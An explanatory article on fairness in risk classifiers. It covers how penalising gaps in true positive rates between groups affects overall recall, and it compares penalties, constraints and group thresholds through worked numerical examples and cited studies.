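# The fairness–recall trade-off in risk classifiers: what it costs to narrow gaps in true positive rates

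## What do recall and a gap in true positive rates measure?

A risk classifier is a model that estimates how likely each person is to suffer or cause a particular harm. Hospitals use such models to find patients whose kidneys may soon fail, education ministries to find pupils likely to drop out, and courts to judge who may reoffend. The model usually gives each person a score, and the organisation flags everyone whose score is above a cut-off, called the risk threshold. The model misses some true cases, and it often misses a larger share of them in one group than in another. Developers can train it to narrow that difference by adding a penalty for it. The penalty weight sets how heavily this penalty counts, and a heavier penalty can leave the model finding fewer cases in total.

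### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people for an illness that 1,000 of them will develop. Group A has 8,000 members and group B has 2,000, and one in ten people in each group will fall ill. The clinic can follow up 1,500 people, so it flags the 1,500 with the highest risk scores.

| | Cases flagged (true positives) | Cases missed (false negatives) | Others flagged (false positives) | Others not flagged (true negatives) |
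|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 560 | 240 | 640 | 6,560 |
| Group B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Everyone | 660 | 340 | 840 | 8,160 |

Overall recall is the share of all true cases that the programme flags, here 660 out of 1,000, or 66%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are true cases, 660 out of 1,500, or 44%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the programme flags, 840 out of 9,000, or about 9%. The base rate, the share of people who are true cases, is 10%. The programme has the capacity to flag 1,500 people, or 15% of the population.

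Recall and precision can differ greatly. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, describe a classifier that screens 100 patients, ten of them diseased, and flags only one, correctly. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. It classifies 91 of the 100 patients correctly, but the other nine are all diseased patients it missed.

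The number of people a program can serve limits the recall its model can reach. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes a model built for the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office to identify people likely to return to the criminal justice system, so that staff could prepare social-service plans for them in advance. At the start of 2017, the data covered 415,614 people with more than one earlier case or booking, and 18,374 of them (4.4%) had a new one within six months. The developers judged 150 plans a reasonable workload for the staff. Of the 150 people with the highest scores, 109 did return, so precision was 73% and recall was 0.6%. Even if all 150 had returned, recall would have been only 0.8%.

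Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) point out in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* that precision, recall and accuracy rise and fall together when a list has a fixed length. On a given set of people, each of the three depends only on how many of the places go to true cases. The three need not move together under a fixed risk threshold. In *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2025) flagged every patient whose estimated chance of progressing to end-stage kidney disease exceeded 15%, regardless of how many there were. Under such a rule, recall can go up simply because the model flags more people, which also produces more false alarms.

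Errors in the record of who was a true case carry over into recall. In Los Angeles, a person counted as a true case if they had a new booking or a new case at the City Attorney's Office. Rodolfa and colleagues warn that this is a poor measure of whether someone committed a new offence, because many offences never lead to an arrest and enforcement differs between communities. A model could therefore find the same share of recorded cases in two groups but quite different shares of the people who committed new offences.

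### The gap between groups

A group's true positive rate (TPR), which medical writers call sensitivity, is recall computed within that group. In the made-up clinic, the TPR is 70% in group A (560 of 800 cases) and 50% in group B (100 of 200), so the TPR gap is 20 percentage points. The classifier misses 50% of the people in group B who will fall ill, compared with 30% in group A.

Researchers express the gap as a difference or a ratio. Nakamoto and colleagues subtract a group's TPR from that of a reference group, so a positive number means the group fares worse. Others prefer a ratio, which is easier to read when capacity is tiny. In Los Angeles, the unadjusted list reached 0.66% of the white people who returned and 0.81% of those in the best-served group. The difference of 0.15 percentage points looks negligible, but as a ratio, the best-served group's chance of help was more than a fifth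 higher.

The best-known standard for the gap comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Write Y = 1 for a true case, Ŷ = 1 for a flag and G for the group. A classifier meets their criterion of equal opportunity when

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Equal opportunity requires that true cases have the same chance of being flagged whichever group they belong to, so the gap in true positive rates (TPRs) is zero. Demographic parity, an older standard, requires that the same share of each group be flagged, whether or not its members are true cases. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal false positive rates as well as equal TPRs.

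The clinic satisfies demographic parity because it flags 15% of each group (1,200 of the 8,000 people in group A and 300 of the 2,000 in group B), yet it still misses half the cases in group B. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly because equal proportions can hide careful selection in one group and careless selection in another. They also pointed out that demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier when base rates differ. Equal opportunity always allows a perfect classifier, since its TPR is 100% in every group.

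Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 as their test case. Here, getting a loan corresponds to being flagged, and the people who would not default are the true cases. Among those people, Black applicants were much less likely than white or Asian applicants to qualify under a single cut-off. Hardt and colleagues then calculated the profit of a lender who gains on a loan only if the borrower's chance of avoiding default is at least 82%. Separate cut-offs that equalised the TPRs kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, compared with 80.2% under equalized odds and 69.8% under demographic parity. These losses are in profit rather than recall and do not convert into missed cases, but they show that the size of the loss depends heavily on the fairness criterion.

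A zero gap does not prove that a classifier is fair, as Hardt and colleagues point out. They constructed two situations that a test using only outcomes, groups and scores cannot distinguish. In one, the most accurate score draws on group membership itself. In the other, it draws only on something like wealth, which bears directly on repayment. They recommend treating a gap as a reason to investigate further.

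Papers differ on which outcome they call "positive". *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early-warning systems for students, counts a student as positive when the system predicts success. Its true positive rate is therefore the share of successful students whom the system does not flag, and a struggling student whom the system fails to flag is a false positive. Readers need to swap the labels before comparing its results with those of a programme that counts people in trouble as positive.

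### How the group rates add up

Overall recall is the average of the group TPRs, each weighted by that group's share of all true cases. For two groups,

overall recall = w_A × TPR_A + w_B × TPR_B,

where w_A is the number of true cases in group A divided by the number in both groups together, and w_B is the same for group B. The proof is short. Each group's true positives equal its TPR times its number of cases; add these up, then divide by all the cases. In the clinic the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% gives the 66% found earlier.

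The gap is the difference between the two groups' true positive rates, and recall is their weighted average, so recall can rise, fall or stay the same when the gap narrows. When the gap is zero, recall equals the rate the groups share, so closing the gap raises recall if that rate is above the old average of 66% and lowers it if it is below. If the clinic raises group B's rate to 70%, it finds 40 more cases. If it instead lets group A's rate fall to 50%, which is called levelling down, it misses 160 more cases and helps nobody. If both groups' rates move to 66%, the clinic finds 32 fewer cases in group A and 32 more in group B, so the total stays the same.

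One percentage point of TPR is eight people in group A and two in group B, so group B's TPR has to rise by four points to offset each one-point fall in group A's. Which of these outcomes a penalty produces in a real classifier depends on the capacity and on how well the scores separate true cases from everyone else in each group.

The smaller a group is, the less a rise in its TPR adds to overall recall. In the kidney study, 2,817 of 67,901 patients progressed to end-stage disease, and the model trained without any penalty identified 37% of them. Among the 1,434 Asian patients, about 7% progressed, or roughly 100 people, and the model identified 19% of these, or about 19 people. Doubling their TPR to 38%, the rate for white patients, would identify about 19 more and raise overall recall by about 0.7 percentage points. White patients made up about three-quarters of all cases, so a fall of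 one percentage point in their TPR would cancel that gain.

The weights in the formula are each group's share of cases, not of people. Asian patients were about 2% of the kidney sample but between 3% and 4% of those who progressed, because their base rate was higher. The groups must also cover everyone without overlapping. Some patients in the study belonged to two of its groups, so summing over those groups would count them twice.

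A developer who tracks only overall recall can therefore overlook a very low true positive rate in a small group. Tracking only the gap can lead a developer to count a change as a success even though the classifier now misses 160 more cases in a large group.

### When a flag helps and when it punishes

Equal opportunity grew out of examples such as loans and college places, where people want the positive decision. People may or may not want a risk flag. If a flag leads to treatment, the people wronged by an error are those who needed treatment but weren't flagged. Their share of everyone who needed treatment is one minus the TPR. Grazioso and colleagues describe a diagnostic model with a TPR of 90% in one group and 60% in another. Sick people in the second group go undiagnosed four times as often (40% against 10%), despite having the same medical need.

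The Los Angeles programme was this kind of helping programme. Staff would act on a plan only if the person came back with a new case, so a false positive wasted some staff time but did little harm. People who returned and had no plan waiting lost out, so Rodolfa and colleagues compared recall between groups. They also had a practical reason to use recall. When a programme can reach fewer than one case in a hundred, the share of cases missed is close to 100% in every group, so ratios between those shares are of little use for comparing groups.

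Sometimes the goal is a higher TPR for one group rather than equal TPRs. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Black residents were 14% of the population but about 60% of the people who later became homeless in the data used to check a prevention model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the model should have a higher TPR for Black people than for white people, and reports that average Black-to-white TPR ratios of 1.34 and 1.14 meet this goal.

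When a flag leads to punishment, false positives are the main concern. The general rule in *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing classifiers (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), is to look at false negatives when the intervention assists people and at false positives when it could hurt them. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) gives similar advice, but recommends comparing precision for punitive uses.

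Their invented insurance example shows that a TPR gap does not measure how a classifier treats honest claimants. The classifier flags 7 of 14 fraudulent claims by men and 2 of 7 by women, a TPR gap of 21 points. It also flags 6 of 28 honest claims by men and 6 of 14 by women, so honest women face investigation at twice the rate of honest men. Equalising the TPRs would mean catching more of the fraudulent claims by women or fewer of those by men, which would not necessarily reduce the rate at which honest women are investigated.

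American courts use a score called COMPAS to predict reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that the score's false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones, while its false negative rate was about twice as high for white defendants. Black defendants therefore had the higher TPR. In a screening clinic, a higher TPR would mean better service, but in a bail hearing it means that more of the people who would go on to reoffend are labelled high-risk, which does not benefit them.

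Many programmes fall somewhere between assistance and punishment. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) observes that mentoring or help with finding work may benefit even people who would not have been rearrested, depending on how welcome and how restrictive the help is. A single flag can also help one person while punishing another. Saleiro and colleagues list housing inspections among the punitive uses because owners face fines and repair bills. Rodolfa and colleagues, working with the inspectors of San Jose, California, treated them as assistance to tenants and compared recall between richer and poorer neighbourhoods. The TPR gap reflects false negatives, which leave tenants in dangerous buildings that the model missed, but not false positives, which subject owners of sound buildings to inspections.

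## How is a penalty on the gap built into a classifier?

To train a classifier, a developer chooses a formula for how badly it performs, called the loss, and a computer searches for the settings that make the loss as small as possible. An ordinary loss measures only prediction error. A developer who also wants a small TPR gap adds a second term:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × TPR gap.

The prediction loss is usually cross-entropy. If the model gives someone a probability p of being a true case, cross-entropy is −log p if they are one and −log(1 − p) if they are not. A true case given a probability of 90% therefore adds 0.11 to the loss, while one given 10% adds 2.30. The penalty weight λ sets how much the gap counts relative to the prediction loss. At λ = 0, the penalty is zero and the result is an ordinary classifier. At λ = 2, narrowing the gap by one percentage point lowers the total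 loss as long as the prediction loss rises by less than 0.02.

This formula does not include overall recall. The prediction loss combines errors on true cases with errors on everyone else, so a model with a lower total loss may flag either more or fewer true cases.

In *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, Bechavod and Ligett (2017) include two weighted penalties in the objective, one on the gap in false positive rates and one on the gap in false negative rates. The second gap is the same size as the TPR gap, because the false negative rate is one minus the TPR. Setting either weight to zero removes that penalty.

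### Why training needs a substitute for the gap

Most classifiers learn by gradient descent. The computer works out how a tiny change in each setting would affect the loss, then moves every setting a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent can't reduce the TPR gap directly, because the gap is flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps in between. For example, if a patient in the clinic's group B will fall ill and has a score just below the risk threshold, raising the score slightly has no effect on the gap until the score crosses the threshold, when group B's TPR jumps by half a percentage point (one patient in 200).

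Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026) point out in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* that the same difficulty affects any fairness measure that counts yes-or-no decisions. Some researchers search over the decisions directly with mixed-integer programming, but Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* that this takes too much computation on large datasets. Most developers instead replace the gap with a smooth stand-in called a surrogate.

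Nakamoto and colleagues use a surrogate equal to the average predicted probability for true cases in the reference group minus the average for true cases in the other group. Bechavod and Ligett use the average distance of each group's cases from the decision boundary, the line between people the classifier flags and people it does not.

A third surrogate compares prediction losses. In *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) penalise the absolute difference between a group's average loss and the average loss for everyone with the same true outcome. For true cases, the average loss is the average of −log p, which they treat as an approximation to −log TPR. The difference between two groups' losses is then roughly the logarithm of the ratio of their TPRs, which is zero when the TPRs are equal.

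Shen and colleagues also show that this penalty is equivalent to changing the weight on each group's loss. In the clinic, group A's 800 true cases are 8% of the people in the average loss and group B's 200 are 2%, so their weights start at 0.08 and 0.02. While group B has the higher loss, a penalty with λ = 0.05 changes these weights to 0.03 and 0.07. With λ = 0.1, the weight on group A's cases is −0.02, so the total loss falls when the model does worse on them. Once group A's loss exceeds group B's, the two adjustments swap signs and the weight on group A's cases becomes positive again.

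A surrogate can be zero while the TPR gap is still wide. Suppose the risk threshold is 15%. In one group, the model gives half the true cases a probability of 10% and the other half 30%. In another group, it gives every true case 20%. The average is 20% in both groups, so a surrogate that compares these averages is zero, but the TPR is 50% in the first group and 100% in the second. Bechavod and Ligett deal with this by training models with the surrogate at a range of weights, then choosing among them by their actual errors and gaps.

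Song and colleagues worked out when a surrogate leads to the right decisions given unlimited data. The slopes of the surrogate and the prediction loss at the decision boundary have to match in a particular way, so a surrogate that works with one prediction loss may fail with another.

### A penalty for several groups

Nakamoto and colleagues penalise gaps for Black, Asian and Hispanic non-white patients, with white patients as the reference group. Their loss is

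L = cross-entropy summed over all patients + the sum over groups of λ_g × n_g × U_g.

U_g is the difference in average predicted probability between the reference group's true cases and group g's, n_g is the number of people in group g, and λ_g is the penalty weight for that group. The cross-entropy term grows with the number of patients, while U_g always lies between −1 and 1, so multiplying by n_g keeps the penalty from becoming negligible in a large dataset.

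They then convert the problem into one that standard software can solve, adapting a technique from *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018). First they replace cross-entropy with the expected number of errors, so that each decision to flag or not flag a person adds a fixed amount to the loss. Flagging someone who is not a true case adds 1, and so does missing a true case. Flagging a true case would normally add nothing, but the penalty changes this. If the patient belongs to a penalised group g, flagging them subtracts λ_g × n_g ÷ (number of true cases in group g) from the loss. If the patient belongs to the reference group, flagging them adds λ_g × n_g ÷ (number of true cases in the reference group), summed over the penalised groups.

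Each patient's training label is the decision with the lower loss, and the patient's weight is the difference between the two decisions' losses. An ordinary weighted logistic regression is then trained on these labels and weights, though any other classifier that accepts weights would also work.

To see the effect on the clinic's training data, let group A be the reference group and group B the penalised one, so n_B is 2,000. People who are not true cases keep a weight of 1 throughout.

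| λ | Weight of group B's true cases | Weight of group A's true cases | Training label of group A's true cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Case |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 | Case |
| 0.4 | 5 | 0 | None (ignored) |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | Not a case |

A small λ gives more weight to group B's true cases and less to group A's. At λ = 0.4, the people in group A who will fall ill have no effect on the fitted regression. Above 0.4, they affect it as if they would stay healthy.

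Since each group has its own λ, a developer would have to choose three numbers for the kidney model, none with an obvious meaning. Nakamoto and colleagues choose them automatically with a separate number, α, between 0 and 1. They draw many sets of λ values at random, train a model with each, and score it on patients held back from training. The score to be minimised is

α × (remaining gap ÷ gap without a penalty) + (1 − α) × (accuracy lost ÷ (accuracy without a penalty − 50%)).

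The score adds the gap, multiplied by α, to the loss of accuracy, multiplied by 1 − α, and a lower score is better. Both parts use the classifier's yes-or-no decisions. Raising α from 0 to 1 moves the score from counting only accuracy to counting only the gap. Suppose a set of model weights halves the gap and lowers accuracy from 95% to 90.5%. At α = 0.5 its score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, compared with 0.50 for the unpenalised model. With several groups, the developer decides whether "the gap" means an average weighted by group size, an average that counts every group equally, or the widest single gap.

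The λ values control how each model is trained, and α controls which model the developer keeps. The control α gives is coarse, because in the kidney study 30 combinations of α and gap definition yielded only five different sets of λ values.

The score also uses accuracy, which counts a missed case the same as a false alarm. If the kidney model missed another 100 of the 2,817 patients who progressed, recall would fall by 3.5 percentage points but accuracy by only 0.15. A developer worried about missed cases would do better to include recall in the score.

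### Penalties that stop at parity and penalties that don't

U_g becomes negative once group g moves ahead of the reference group, so the total loss can keep falling after the gap has closed. Nakamoto and colleagues note that at extremely large λ, the loss is smallest when every reference patient has a predicted probability of 0 and everyone in the penalised groups has a probability of 1. The kidney model could only approach this extreme, because race was not among its predictors. The scoring step also offers some protection. It counts a negative gap as zero, so overshooting does not improve the score, and any accuracy lost by overshooting worsens it unless α is 1.

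Bechavod and Ligett instead use the absolute value or the square of the difference, both of which are smallest when the difference is zero. If the penalty applied directly to the clinic's gap of 20 points, the signed, absolute and squared versions would be 0.20, 0.20 and 0.04. If group B then moved 20 points ahead of group A, they would be −0.20, 0.20 and 0.04. Only the signed version falls, so minimising it would favour the reversal. The squared version is easier to minimise because it is smooth at zero, but its slope flattens as the gap shrinks, so it tends to leave a small gap.

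Song and colleagues saw a signed penalty overshoot on real data. They predicted serious payment default among 150,000 borrowers and penalised the TPR gap between people under 25 and everyone else. The gap was 12.7 percentage points without a penalty, fell to 0.15 points at λ = 0.9, then grew to 48.9 points at λ = 2. They attribute this to the penalty's effect on the scores growing in proportion to λ, while the opposing effect of the prediction loss (hinge loss, the usual choice for a support vector machine) is limited. Once the penalty's effect is larger, the scores of the under-25s keep rising.

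For some combinations of loss and penalty, no best model exists once λ passes a certain value. With cross-entropy and a signed penalty on raw scores, the penalized loss can keep falling forever as some people's scores grow towards infinity. The limit on λ depends on the data. In a simulation using demographic parity, Song and colleagues put the limit at 1.18, and the model's decisions got sharply worse above it. They found no such limit with exponential loss, which grows faster than the penalty.

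### Constraints and group thresholds

With a penalty, the developer chooses how much extra prediction error to accept for a given reduction in the gap, and the size of the gap then depends on the data. A constraint instead sets the largest acceptable gap, and training finds the most accurate classifier within that limit. If a regulator requires a gap of at most five points, the developer can use that limit as the constraint. The developer needs a penalty if a hospital has decided how many extra errors it would accept for each point off the gap.

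Agarwal and colleagues turn a constraint into a series of ordinary training problems. For equal opportunity, the constraint limits how far each group's TPR may lie above or below the overall TPR. The algorithm starts with a weight on each limit and trains a classifier using the error penalties that those weights imply. It then raises the weights on any limits the classifier violates and trains again. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game in which one player chooses classifiers to keep the total penalty low and the other chooses weights to penalize violations. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.

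In this procedure, the algorithm finds λ, so the developer doesn't choose it. The gap is limited in both directions, so overshooting parity is also a violation. The result is a mixture of all the classifiers trained along the way, and the system picks one of them at random for each decision. Two patients with identical records could therefore get different answers, which a clinic may find hard to defend. Agarwal and colleagues accept this because mixtures can achieve a better balance of accuracy and fairness than any single classifier in the set.

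Nakamoto and colleagues point out that every penalised model has a matching constraint that would give the same solution. This is of limited practical use because a developer doesn't know in advance which λ gives a gap of five points. They also criticise constrained methods as unstable and computationally demanding, especially when groups differ greatly in size. In their own simulations, though, searching 40 sets of penalty weights took 46 minutes on average, compared with 9 minutes for Agarwal and colleagues' method.

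A third approach leaves training unchanged and gives each group its own risk threshold, sometimes with added randomness, so that the TPRs match. Hardt and colleagues did this with the credit scores. In the clinic, group B would get a lower threshold and, if capacity stays at 1,500, group A would get a higher one. The thresholds are easy to change later. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026), which deals with demographic parity, gives the example of a company that faces stricter rules months after launch. With group thresholds, the company can find new values by a quick search, whereas with a penalty or a constraint it generally has to train a new model.

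Bechavod and Ligett give an example, based on earlier work by other researchers, in which adjusting a finished classifier does far worse than a penalty. Half the people are true cases. Group membership matches the outcome for 90% of people, and a second yes-or-no feature matches it for 80%. The most accurate classifier uses only group membership and is wrong 10% of the time. It has the widest possible gap, since it flags everyone in one group and nobody in the other. Someone who has only this classifier's yes-or-no answers to adjust must decide at random to close the gap, which is wrong half the time. A heavy enough penalty during training produces a classifier that uses the second feature instead, with no gap and an error rate of 20%.

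The example shows the danger of adjusting decisions after discarding the scores, but it isn't evidence against group thresholds in general. In the first group, the true probability of being a case is 97% for people with the second feature and 69% for those without it. In the other group, the probabilities are 31% and 3%. Thresholds of 80% in the first group and 20% in the other would flag exactly the people who have the second feature, as the penalised classifier does.

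All three approaches require data on people's groups for training or for setting the thresholds, but they differ in what they require to classify a new person.

| | What the developer sets | To change the balance later | Group membership at the time of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | How much error to trade for a smaller gap (λ) | Train again | Not needed, unless it is a predictor |
| Constraint | The largest acceptable gap | Train again | Not needed, unless it is a predictor |
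| Group thresholds | A risk threshold for each group | Recompute the thresholds | Needed |

Analyses of group thresholds usually start by assuming that the decision-maker knows everyone's true group, as *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) does. In practice the information may be missing, or an organisation may not want to use it. Nakamoto and colleagues used race and ethnicity to calculate the penalty but deliberately left them out of the predictors. They thought this approach especially suited kidney disease, because a standard formula for kidney function had recently been revised to remove race. But a classifier trained with a penalty can still use group membership as an input, as Bechavod and Ligett's does.

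### Why the same λ can be heavy in one study and light in another

In Bechavod and Ligett's example, the weights run from 0 to 300 to 600. Song and colleagues nearly closed the gap in the credit data at a weight of 0.9. When they replaced hinge loss with logistic regression on the same data and with the same fairness criterion, the gap closed at about 0.4. These weights don't measure how much each developer cared about fairness.

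The effect of a given penalty weight λ depends partly on how the loss is scaled. If the clinic added an identical copy of every record to its dataset, a prediction loss summed over patients would double while the TPR gap stayed the same, so λ would have half its former influence. With a loss averaged over patients, nothing would change. Nakamoto and colleagues' factor n_g solves this problem but makes the effect of λ depend on group size. With the same λ, one point of gap adds nearly six times as much to the loss for the 8,178 Black patients as for the 1,434 Asian patients.

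The effect of a given λ also depends on the surrogate. A difference in average probability can't exceed 1, whereas a difference in distance from the decision boundary has no upper limit, and squaring either one changes its size. Readers can therefore compare two studies by the gaps and recall they achieved, but not by their λ values.

Even within one dataset, λ may be hard to tune. Troxell and colleagues trained neural networks to predict default on 2,102 small-business loans in the United States. They penalised differences in average score between rural and other businesses, and between new and established ones. Small increases in λ often produced a model that predicted default for every loan or for none, whether the penalty was squared, absolute or another form. The remaining gap also varied widely between the data they used to choose λ and the test data. They gave up looking for a moderate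 value and reported only λ = 1,000. At that weight the model put every loan in the same class, and its AUC, a measure of how well scores rank true cases above others, was about 45% lower on average than their own method's.

A heavy penalty can produce a model that gives everyone the same prediction, because such a model has no gap. This can also happen with a penalty on the TPR gap. If the clinic flagged nobody, both groups would have a TPR of 0%, and if it flagged everybody, both would have a TPR of 100%.

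The loan result is still weak evidence about TPR penalties, because Troxell and colleagues penalised the average scores of whole groups, and their dataset was small. A large dataset doesn't guarantee stability, however. On Song and colleagues' 150,000 borrowers, the gap narrowed steadily until it closed. Troxell and colleagues also trained models to detect smiles in more than 200,000 photographs of faces, requiring average scores to match across groups to within 0.001, and the penalised models were right only about half the time. With a tolerance of 0.01, one of the five networks reached 70% accuracy, while two stayed at 50%.

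## Why does a heavier penalty lower overall recall?

A penalty on the gap can lower overall recall even when training works perfectly, which it did not for the small-business loans. A programme with a fixed number of places can give them to the people most likely to be true cases or to the people it could flag to narrow the gap. When these are different people, a heavier penalty moves places from the first set to the second, so the programme finds fewer cases.

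### One threshold finds the most cases

Scores are calibrated if they match what happens, so 30% of people with a score of 30% turn out to be true cases. Flagging 100 such people finds 30 cases on average, and the expected number of cases on any list is the sum of its scores. If the list has 300 places, that sum is largest when they go to the 300 people with the highest scores. Replacing any of them with someone who has a lower score reduces the expected total. This is true whatever groups the people belong to, so the list with the most expected cases uses one risk threshold for everyone.

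Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, proved this for decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. They valued a rule by the violent crimes it prevents, minus a fixed cost for each person detained. The best rule detains everyone whose risk exceeds that cost, and a single threshold is still best if the court can detain only a set number of people. They showed that several fairness criteria, including equal false positive rates, generally require a different threshold for each group. They did not analyse equal TPRs, but a small example shows the same conflict there.

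Groups A and B each have 1,000 people and 100 true cases.

| Group | People | Risk of each | True cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| A | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| A | 800 | 1.25% | 10 |
| B | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| B | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| B | 700 | about 2.86% | 20 |

With 300 places, a threshold of, say, 25% for both groups flags the people with risks of 60%, 40% and 30%. They include 130 of the 200 cases, so recall is 65%. The TPR is 90% in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 50 points.

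The two groups have the same base rate, so base rates can't explain this gap. With the available data, most of A's cases get clearly high risk scores, while many of B's cases get middling ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found the same kind of effect when they simulated two populations with equal average risk. Under a single threshold, the population with more people at the high end had higher detention and false positive rates.

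### How the penalty separates the thresholds

Now suppose the developer chooses the list that maximises

detections − λ × (TPR_A − TPR_B) − μ × places used.

In this formula, λ is the number of detections the developer would give up to shrink the gap by 1 (100 percentage points). It has no such plain meaning in a training loss. μ is set so that the rule uses exactly the places available.

Let P_A and P_B be the numbers of true cases in the two groups. Flagging someone in group A with risk p adds p to the expected detections. It also adds p ÷ P_A to group A's TPR, which widens the gap and so costs λp ÷ P_A, and it uses a place, which costs μ. The flag is worthwhile if

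p × (1 − λ/P_A) > μ.

Flagging someone in group B narrows the gap, so the sign changes:

p × (1 + λ/P_B) > μ.

Group A's threshold is μ ÷ (1 − λ/P_A) and group B's is μ ÷ (1 + λ/P_B), so both equal μ when λ = 0. If each group has 100 cases and λ is 20, the rule multiplies risks in A by 0.8 and risks in B by 1.2, which makes A's threshold 1.5 times B's. The thresholds move further apart as λ grows, and once λ reaches P_A the rule flags nobody in group A.

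The penalty multiplies every risk in a group by the same number, so the ranking within each group stays the same. The multiplier is larger for a group with fewer cases, because each case found there changes the group's TPR more. If group B had only 20 cases, a λ of 20 would double its members' risks in the calculation.

Other researchers have proved more general versions of this rule. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, subtracted λ times a fairness measure from a measure of error and showed that the best classifier compares each person's risk with a shifted threshold. Hardt and colleagues had already shown that two fixed thresholds, one per group, are enough for equal opportunity. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, gave explicit formulas, including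 one that allows different weights for missed cases and false alarms. Their rule for equal opportunity is the one above, with the weight on a false alarm in place of μ.

Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, minimise the error rate plus λ times the gap, with no limit on the number of places. They start from a threshold of 50%, which gives the fewest errors. In the example, each group's true cases are 5% of the combined population. On their scale, a λ of 0.01 would then move the thresholds to 55.6% in group A and 45.5% in group B. They show that λ never needs to exceed the larger of the two groups' true-case shares of the combined population, here 0.05, because beyond that the better-served group's threshold passes 100%.

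### The penalty weight as an exchange rate

To narrow the gap in the example without adding places, the programme can take a place from someone in A at 30% risk and give it to someone in B at 20% risk. Each swap loses 0.1 detections. It lowers A's TPR by 0.3 percentage points and raises B's by 0.2, narrowing the gap by 0.5 points. The programme therefore loses 0.2 detections for each percentage point it narrows the gap, or 20 per unit of gap.

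After 100 swaps, groups A and B both have a TPR of 60%. Group A has lost 30 detections and group B has gained 20, so the programme now finds 120 cases instead of 130, and overall recall has fallen from 65% to 60%.

The penalised rule switches from the original list to the equal list when λ passes 20. The equal list scores 120 at any λ, because it has no gap to penalise. The original list scores 130 − 10 × 0.5 = 125 at λ = 10, so the rule keeps it, but only 115 at λ = 30, so the rule chooses the equal list. A developer who sets λ to 30 has in effect decided that closing the gap by one percentage point is worth missing up to 0.3 more cases.

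Other swaps lose more detections for the same reduction in the gap. Flagging someone in group B with a 20% risk instead of someone in group A with a 60% risk loses 50 detections per unit of gap. With the signed penalty, the rule would start making these swaps once λ passed 50, and would end up flagging nobody in group A and finding 80 cases, all in group B. A penalty on the absolute gap would stop the swaps once the two groups' true positive rates were equal.

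Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, used this exchange rate in an algorithm for equalizing selection rates rather than true positive rates. They start from the most accurate decisions and score each possible change by the reduction in the gap divided by the accuracy lost. They then make the changes in order, starting with the highest score, until the gap is small enough.

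A developer can also reach the equal list without choosing a λ. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit for fairness, lets a clinic cap the share of people it flags and then maximise recall in whichever group has the lowest. When the cap is binding, this generally makes the groups' recall equal, because places on the list can be moved from a group with higher recall to one with lower recall.

The fall in recall doesn't depend on the numbers in this example. Suppose list 1 is the best available at a lower weight λ₁, and list 2 is the best at a higher weight λ₂. Write D for the detections on a list and G for its gap. List 1 scores at least as well as list 2 at λ₁, and list 2 scores at least as well as list 1 at λ₂. Rearranging these two facts gives

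λ₁ × (G₁ − G₂) ≤ D₁ − D₂ ≤ λ₂ × (G₁ − G₂).

Since λ₂ is the larger weight, G₁ − G₂ can't be negative, and so neither can D₁ − D₂. A heavier penalty therefore never widens the gap or adds detections. The inequality also shows that the number of detections lost for each unit the gap narrows lies between the two weights. Zeng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the error rate, which never falls as the weight rises from zero.

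### Why the first points are cheap and the last ones expensive

In the example, each point by which the gap narrows lowers overall recall by the same amount, because everyone who loses a place has a risk of 30% and everyone who gains one has a risk of 20%. Real risk scores usually vary more smoothly. Suppose instead that the 100 people in group A with a risk of 30% have risks spread evenly between 25% and 35%. Suppose also that 100 people in group B have risks spread evenly between 15% and 25%, and the 800 below them all have a risk of 5%. The common threshold is still 25%, and 130 cases are still found.

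The first swap now takes a place from someone in A with a risk just above 25% and gives it to someone in B with a risk just below 25%. This loses almost no detections but narrows the gap by half a point. The next swap involves two people slightly further from the threshold, so it loses slightly more detections. By the time the gap closes, the programme is taking places from people with a 35% risk and giving them to people with a 15% risk.

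| Gap (percentage points) | Cases found, smooth risks | Cases found, original example |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 130.0 | 130 |
| 40 | 129.6 | 128 |
| 25 | 127.5 | 125 |
| 10 | 123.6 | 122 |
| 0 | 120.0 | 120 |

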